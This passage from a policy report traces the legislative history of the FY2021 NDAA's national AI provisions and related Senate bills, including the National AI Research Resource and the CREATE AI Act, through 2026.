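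NSF's authorized sums are difficult to compare with later appropriations because Congress funds the foundation mainly through broad accounts for research and education, which have no line matching the AI total in Division E. For fiscal year 2024, the law authorized just over $1 billion for NSF's AI work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking AI Provisions in FY24 Appropriations Bills* describes the AI items that the two chambers proposed separately in several spending bills that year.

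### How much came from the commission

H.R. 6216 and the commission's first-quarter memo both date from March 2020, so the memo is unlikely to be the source of the bill. The Science Committee's staff may have read the interim report the commission published in November 2019, but most of the evidence suggests the bill had other origins.

The Computing Research Association said that the law would "cap over two years of work" by computing researchers, who had written a national roadmap for AI research and then helped turn it into legislation. The House Science Committee was interested in the social and ethical side of AI by about 2019, according to HFES's *Policy Update National AI R&D Strategic Plan*, a briefing for human factors specialists. In the Senate, Martin Heinrich had filed a civilian AI initiative as an amendment to the previous year's defense bill, according to his office's *Heinrich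 Files Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as Amendment to Defense Bill*.

The House Armed Services Committee also treated the two efforts as separate. In its markup log, it labeled one amendment from Langevin and one from Stefanik as commission recommendations. Horn's amendment, in the same package, does not have that label. When the House passed the final text, Johnson and Lucas thanked other committees and "dozens of stakeholders" but did not mention the commission.

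The two plans also differed on money. The commission set a one-year target of $2 billion for non-defense AI research, while Division E authorized $1.14 billion for its four agencies in fiscal year 2021, and NSF's share then grew by only 5 percent a year. The comparison is rough because the commission's target also covered agencies outside Division E, but Congress was clearly not following the commission's budget.

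Congress was therefore already working on most of Division E, including the White House office, the two committees, the institutes, NIST's framework and the education programs. The commission's support for more civilian research funding was closer to an endorsement, because the commissioners and the Science Committee had reached the same position separately.

The NAIRR task force is the part of the law that the commission most plausibly originated, since it was missing from H.R. 6216 and resembles a proposal in the March memo. But Stanford HAI said that it had "a leading role" in shaping the legislation.

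### What Johnson and Lucas said

In the House Science Committee's announcement of H.R. 6216, Johnson called for American leadership in AI and for "trustworthy AI systems". She wanted research and training to follow principles of ethics, safety, security, fairness and transparency, and repeated those principles when the House passed the bill in July. Neither she nor Lucas presented the bill as a military measure.

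Lucas emphasized economic growth. He said that without a broad national strategy the United States would "lose our narrow global advantage", and he praised the bill for addressing a wide range of issues. He did not repeat Johnson's list of principles, but this was a difference of emphasis, as they had written the bill together and its provisions served both aims.

Johnson and Lucas combined the two arguments in a joint statement published by the House Science Committee in December 2020. They said that technological progress need not come at the expense of safety or fairness, and that building American values into technology was "central to our economic competitiveness and national security". They also described the law as a signal to allies and adversaries. Their idea of national security was broader than the one behind Stefanik's argument about China, because they saw a strong research system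 that people could trust as a security asset.

The ethics provision is a weak point in the argument. Johnson and Lucas had proposed making researchers consider possible harms before they received federal money, but the final law left that requirement out. They did not mention this in their December statement.

Johnson left Congress in January 2023, and Lucas became chairman of the Science Committee. In 2024 he opened a markup of nine AI bills by quoting Speaker Mike Johnson on the need to encourage innovation, stay competitive, protect national security and ensure "safe and trustworthy technology", according to Tech Policy Press's *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. Lucas said the bills would expand the use of AI. He put safety and trust alongside competition, as the 2020 joint statement had.

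### Division E in 2026

Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021) called the FY2021 act's AI provisions the most substantial federal AI legislation until then. Division E is still the legal basis for much of the government's civilian AI work. The initiative ends on 1 January 2031 unless Congress extends it.

The law requires a coordinating office until then, but the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy may "establish or designate" it, and so could give its tasks to an existing team. The advisory committee must also keep reporting at least once every three years. The Secretary of Commerce appointed its first members in April 2022, more than three months after its first report was due.

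NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, a few weeks after the two-year deadline. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The framework is easy to revise in this way because it is still voluntary, so no company's legal duties depend on its wording.

The definition of AI may be the most widely used part of Division E. It covers a "machine-based system" that, for objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. Johnson and Lucas had included it in H.R. 6216, in wording very close to a 2019 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. President Biden's main AI executive order of October 2023 and President Trump's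 order of January 2025 both adopted the statutory definition, although the two disagreed about much else in AI policy. The OECD added generated content, such as text and images, to its own definition in 2023.

Lawmakers also base new bills on the 2020 act. In April 2026, draft legislation from Rep. Lieu's office (2026) drew on the act's definitions for a section on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal center that tests advanced AI systems. H.R. 9363, introduced on 18 June 2026, would amend the act to establish a center for AI research, development and evaluation, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 9363* (2026).

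When the House Science Committee considered H.R. 9363, members agreed by voice vote that CAISI should assess trends in autonomous AI research and development. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, offered and withdrew an amendment to authorize appropriations. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, withdrew another that would have let the center hire enough technical experts to do its work.

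## Heinrich, Portman and Rounds: the Senate's bills

Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, wrote their AI proposals as separate bills and then tried to get the text into the NDAA. Most of these bills never left committee, but parts of several became law. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican on the Armed Services Committee, had a smaller documented role in the FY2021 and FY2022 acts and later became a leader on AI.

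Portman and Heinrich, an engineer by training, founded the Senate AI Caucus in 2019, mainly to connect members and staff with AI experts in companies, universities and the executive branch, according to MeriTalk's *Senators Launch Bipartisan AI Caucus*. In *Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman* (2023), Portman recalled that they had wanted the Senate to have its own AI expertise. A caucus is an informal group that cannot amend or approve bills, so the two senators still depended on the committees.

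The Senate AI Caucus counts 15 bills that have become law since 2019 and lists some of them on its *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* page. The count includes bills that Congress folded into larger acts, sometimes after removing much of their text. The AI in Government Act, which set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, became law through the December 2020 spending package rather than the NDAA.

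### The Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act

Heinrich and Portman introduced the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act (S. 1558) with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, in May 2019, ten months before the commission sent Congress its first quarterly memo. The senators proposed spending $2.2 billion over five years and creating a national coordination office, a committee of federal agencies and an outside advisory committee, according to FedManager's *Senate Introduces National Strategy On Artificial Intelligence*. The bill died in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2019).

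The sponsors also filed the entire text as an amendment to the FY2020 defense bill. They had more success that year with a narrower proposal, the Armed Forces Digital Advantage Act, to create a military career track for computer scientists. The Armed Services Committee added it to the defense bill through an amendment from Heinrich, according to his *Highlights FY20 National Defense Authorization Act*. Portman links it to sections 230 and 231 of the FY2020 act.

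The caucus says S. 1558 became sections 5101 through 5105 of the FY2021 act, the opening part of Division E. Those sections create the three bodies the senators had proposed, but the text came from Johnson and Lucas's House bill. S. 1558 was therefore probably more an early model for the law's structure than the source of its wording. Congress authorized almost three times as much money as the senators had sought. The commission could not have originated this structure, since S. 1558 also predates the commission's November 2019 interim report.

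### The AI for the Armed Forces Act

The Artificial Intelligence for the Armed Forces Act (S. 3965), which Heinrich and Portman introduced on 16 June 2020, followed the commission much more closely. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, reported that the bill would give the JAIC a three-star director who reported directly to the Secretary of Defense. The commission had asked for both in March. The bill would also train and certify Pentagon human resources staff to recruit AI and cyber specialists, according to Ripon Advance's *Portman proposes bipartisan bill to increase number of military AI, cyber experts*.

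S. 3965 died in committee as a separate bill, but Portman and the caucus both link it to sections 1751 and 594 of the FY2021 act.

Section 1751, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title XVII, Section 1751*, required new guidance on direct hiring, but only "where beneficial". Any such guidance had to tell managers to use direct hiring for AI, data and software staff as much as practicable. It also had to favor using panels of subject experts over human resources staff to judge applicants, and to encourage referral bonuses and reviews of applicants' electronic portfolios. The Secretary then had a year to report to the Armed Services Committees on the guidance's effects, including how long hiring took and how good the new employees were.

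The portfolio reviews were the commission's idea. Section 594 covers the computational thinking test for recruits, which the commission had also supported.

Section 1751 is about hiring and section 594 is about testing, so the caucus is inaccurate in describing them as putting the commission's "AI training recommendations" into law. Neither section contains the training program for human resources staff that the senators had proposed.

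A lesser-known bill of Portman's matches the final act more closely. He and Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, proposed that the Pentagon report on its role in developing AI standards and on whether it could assign active-duty troops to the JAIC, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Standards and National Security Act*. On 2 July 2020 the Senate agreed by voice vote to require a briefing on assigning the troops, as recorded in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 1977 to Senate Amendment 2301* (2020). Section 231 of the final act added both subjects to the JAIC's regular reports to Congress.

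### The National AI Research Resource

The NAIRR, a shared supply of computing power and data, took a long time to go from a commission memo to a working program. The commission proposed it in March 2020. Heinrich and Portman then sponsored the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act in the Senate, and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, led the House version. The House Armed Services Committee included the proposal in its defense bill at the July 2020 markup, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Armed Services Committee Proposes $740.5B NDAA to Establish National Cloud*.

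Congress enacted it as section 5106 of the FY2021 act. The text in the U.S. Code called for a task force of twelve experts, with four each from government, universities and private organizations. The directors of NSF and the White House science office, or people they chose, would lead it. The members had to recommend:

- who should own and run the resource,
- what computing, data and teaching tools it needed,
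- how to overcome barriers to using government data,
- how to protect security, privacy and civil rights, and
- how to pay for it over the long term.

The enacted definition drops the commission's reference to the cloud and describes a system that gives researchers and students computing power alongside public data sets. The change left the task force free to consider other designs, such as government supercomputers.

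Portman wrote in 2023 that the commission had developed the "original NAIRR concept", while Stanford HAI claimed a leading role in the legislation. Heinrich credited both in *READ OUT*, a 2023 press release, tracing the recommendation to the commission's final report and saying Stanford HAI had "significantly advanced the concept". However, the final report came out two months after section 5106 became law, so the relevant source for the law is the March 2020 memo.

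Both claims can be true, because Portman was describing the idea and Stanford HAI was describing the legislation. The commission's claim is better documented, since it sent Congress draft text before the act. Stanford HAI may well have helped turn that proposal into the final section, but it was describing its own work and did not say which clauses it had influenced. Heinrich's account supports Stanford HAI's involvement but does not show how large it was.

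Under the law's timetable, the task force would have finished around November 2022. It published its final report in January 2023, with a plan costing about $2.6 billion over six years. Section 5106 had authorized only the planning, so Congress needed to pass another law to create the resource permanently. Heinrich introduced the CREATE AI Act for this purpose in July 2023, and Portman, who had left the Senate by then, urged Congress to pass it.

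The executive branch acted first, when NSF launched a pilot version of the NAIRR in January 2024 under President Biden's AI executive order. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR* reports that the pilot was still running without permanent status in April 2026.

That month Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, reintroduced the bill with Heinrich, Rounds and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat. The U.S. Senate's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) would give NSF a year to establish the resource and an office to run it. Researchers, teachers and students at American universities and nonprofits could apply, as could some small businesses with federal funding. The bill would exclude people working for certain foreign governments. NSF could charge fees but would have to offer a free tier.

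The bill does not authorize a specific sum. The resource would rely on computing power, data and software provided by federal agencies, states and private organizations, along with any fees and any money NSF could find in its budget. The bill is therefore cheaper to support than the task force's plan, but the size of the resource is uncertain. The House Science Committee has approved a companion bill, according to its *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026).

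### The 2021 bills and the final act

In May 2021, two months after the commission's final report, Heinrich and Portman introduced two more bills, which they presented as ways to carry out the commission's recommendations. The larger was the Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Transparency Act (S. 1705). Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich, Portman Announce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Bills* describes it in five parts. Like S. 3965, the bill went to the Armed Services Committee and did not advance further.

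| Proposal in S. 1705 | Result in the FY2022 act |
|---|---|
| Chief digital recruiting officers for the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies | Pentagon only, in section 909 |
| A $50 million pilot fund for promising military AI prototypes | Probably dropped |
| A plan for the resources the Pentagon needs to build, test, field and update AI | A related plan, in section 1531 |
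| A statement urging NSF to make AI safety and AI ethics themes for its research institutes | Probably dropped |
| Accreditation by NIST of organizations that review government AI for effects on privacy and civil rights | Probably dropped |

The recruiting officer, a post Langevin and Stefanik also proposed, would identify the digital skills the Pentagon lacked, recruit technologists and help its offices use direct hiring, according to The Lobby News' *Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Transparency Act of 2021* (2021).

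Section 1531 resembles the senators' resourcing plan but concentrates on infrastructure. According to Stanford HAI, it required a working group from at least ten Pentagon offices to plan the computing systems and tools for developing and testing AI. The plan had to cover governance and technical investments, and the group had 180 days to report to Congress. The Senate committee's version of the bill already provided for a similar working group, according to Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022*.

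Stanford HAI's summary does not list the other three proposals. It also omits section 909, but the three proposals would be harder to overlook because they are specifically about AI, while section 909 concerns digital staff in general.

Losing NIST's accreditation role weakened the "transparency" half of the bill. The senators wanted NIST to certify that outside reviewers were competent to judge AI used by the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and the FBI. The surviving parts deal with recruiting and computing infrastructure. Losing the NSF proposal mattered less, because it was a nonbinding "sense of Congress" and Division E already allowed institutes to study trustworthiness.

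The second bill, the Artificial Intelligence for the Military Act (S. 1776), dealt with education. Portman connects it to section 228 of the FY2022 act, but that section contains a recognizable version of only one of the bill's four proposals. The other three would have added data and AI skills to training for junior leaders, put regular courses on emerging technology into officers' education, and reserved certain posts for officers qualified in emerging technology.

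The fourth proposal was a short course for generals, admirals and senior civilian executives. The Pentagon would have had to start it within a year and certify 20 percent of these leaders in the first year, then another 10 percent each year until it reached 80 percent in the course's seventh year. Section 228 instead gave the Pentagon two years to begin and made the training compulsory for all such leaders within five years.

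### What Rounds contributed

Rounds has the clearest connection to section 228. On 30 September 2021 he introduced S. 2903, whose text appears in Bill Sponsor's *Emerging Technologies Professional Military Education Act of 2021* (2021). Its main section has the same title as section 228 and the same two-year and five-year deadlines, making it a much closer match than the bill Portman cited. According to Bill Sponsor, a New Hampshire Democrat cosponsored S. 2903, and the Senate took no action after sending it to the Armed Services Committee.

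But the committee already had the provision when Rounds introduced his bill. It was section 216 of the defense bill that the U.S. Senate (2021) had printed about a week earlier. Rounds backed the measure by introducing his bill, but he may not have originated it. He may have proposed the section inside the committee and then introduced it separately to show his support, or he may have copied text that someone else had written.

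In his July 2021 statement on the committee's bill, published by DRG News (2021), Rounds discussed cybersecurity, advanced technology to counter China and Russia, and programs in South Dakota, but did not mention AI. He was the senior Republican on the cybersecurity subcommittee, and section 1531 is in the part of the act that covers cyber issues, so some involvement is plausible, but no public document ties him to the section.

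Rounds's record on AI is much fuller from 2023, when he had succeeded Portman as co-chair of the caucus. He, Heinrich, Young and the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, hosted private forums on AI with company leaders, researchers, and labor and civil rights groups. The four also sponsored S. 3050, with Rounds as the lead. The U.S. Senate text of the bill would require a study of vulnerabilities in military AI and create "bug bounty" programs, which pay outsiders to find security flaws. This work came too late to influence the FY2021 and FY2022 acts.

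### What the senators said about AI and security

Heinrich's argument about China mostly concerned values. When he filed S. 1558 as an amendment in 2019, he pointed to China's use of AI surveillance against the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority. According to his office, he warned that ethical, safety and privacy principles would suffer if the United States left AI development to others.

Heinrich treated talent and public trust as parts of the same task. In 2021 he said that recruiting more digital experts, and being open about it, would show adversaries that the United States was ready for AI. He and Portman also wrote to the director of NSF to ask for research institutes devoted to safety and ethics. They argued in Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich, Portman Urge National Science Foundation To Prioritize Safety And Ethics* that people would not use AI they did not trust, and that "our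 AI systems must do what we want them to do." They wanted separate institutes because NSF treated safety and ethics as good practice within other projects rather than as problems to study in their own right.

Portman emphasized national power more. In his 2023 statement, he said China intended to dominate AI by 2030 and had 515 key state laboratories serving its military and commercial aims. He saw the NAIRR as part of the answer because it would let talented researchers pursue ideas without joining a large technology company. He also wanted the United States to play a larger role in international standards bodies, where he feared Chinese organizations could make AI surveillance seem normal. For the military, he favored practical uses such as predicting when ships and aircraft need maintenance.

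In the same statement, Portman opposed a single AI regulator, which he called a "Food and Drug Administration for algorithms". He compared AI to steam power and electricity, which have too many uses for one set of rules. He said that agencies already had many relevant powers, and that anyone proposing new ones should first show where the existing ones fell short. Otherwise, he argued, Congress risked slowing innovation that could help solve problems such as unfair bias.

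Portman did allow for some new measures, including clearer rules on legal liability, labels for AI products, and "structures to monitor and manage novel risks from the most advanced AI systems". The last exception is a large one because the most advanced systems are general-purpose models, whose risks do not clearly belong to the agency for medicine, transport or banking. His argument against a single regulator for every use of AI is convincing, but it is much less convincing as an argument against a specialized body for the most capable models.

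Rounds also preferred to legislate piece by piece, though he spoke more about procedure than principle. In July 2024 he told Axios that the defense bill was full of AI provisions and that other committees would adapt existing rules in their own areas (*What's inside the Senate NDAA for tech*, 2024). "I don't see a megabill coming in on AI," he said. As chairman of the cybersecurity subcommittee, he was still well placed to use that method in 2026. In his statement on the FY2027 bill, *Rounds Secures National Defense Victories*, he called the NDAA the committee's "hallmark" legislation and said this was the 12th one he had worked on.

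Heinrich's main theme has changed little. When he reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in 2026, he said it would help the country "develop and deploy AI responsibly" while widening access to research tools (Senator Martin Heinrich, *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*).
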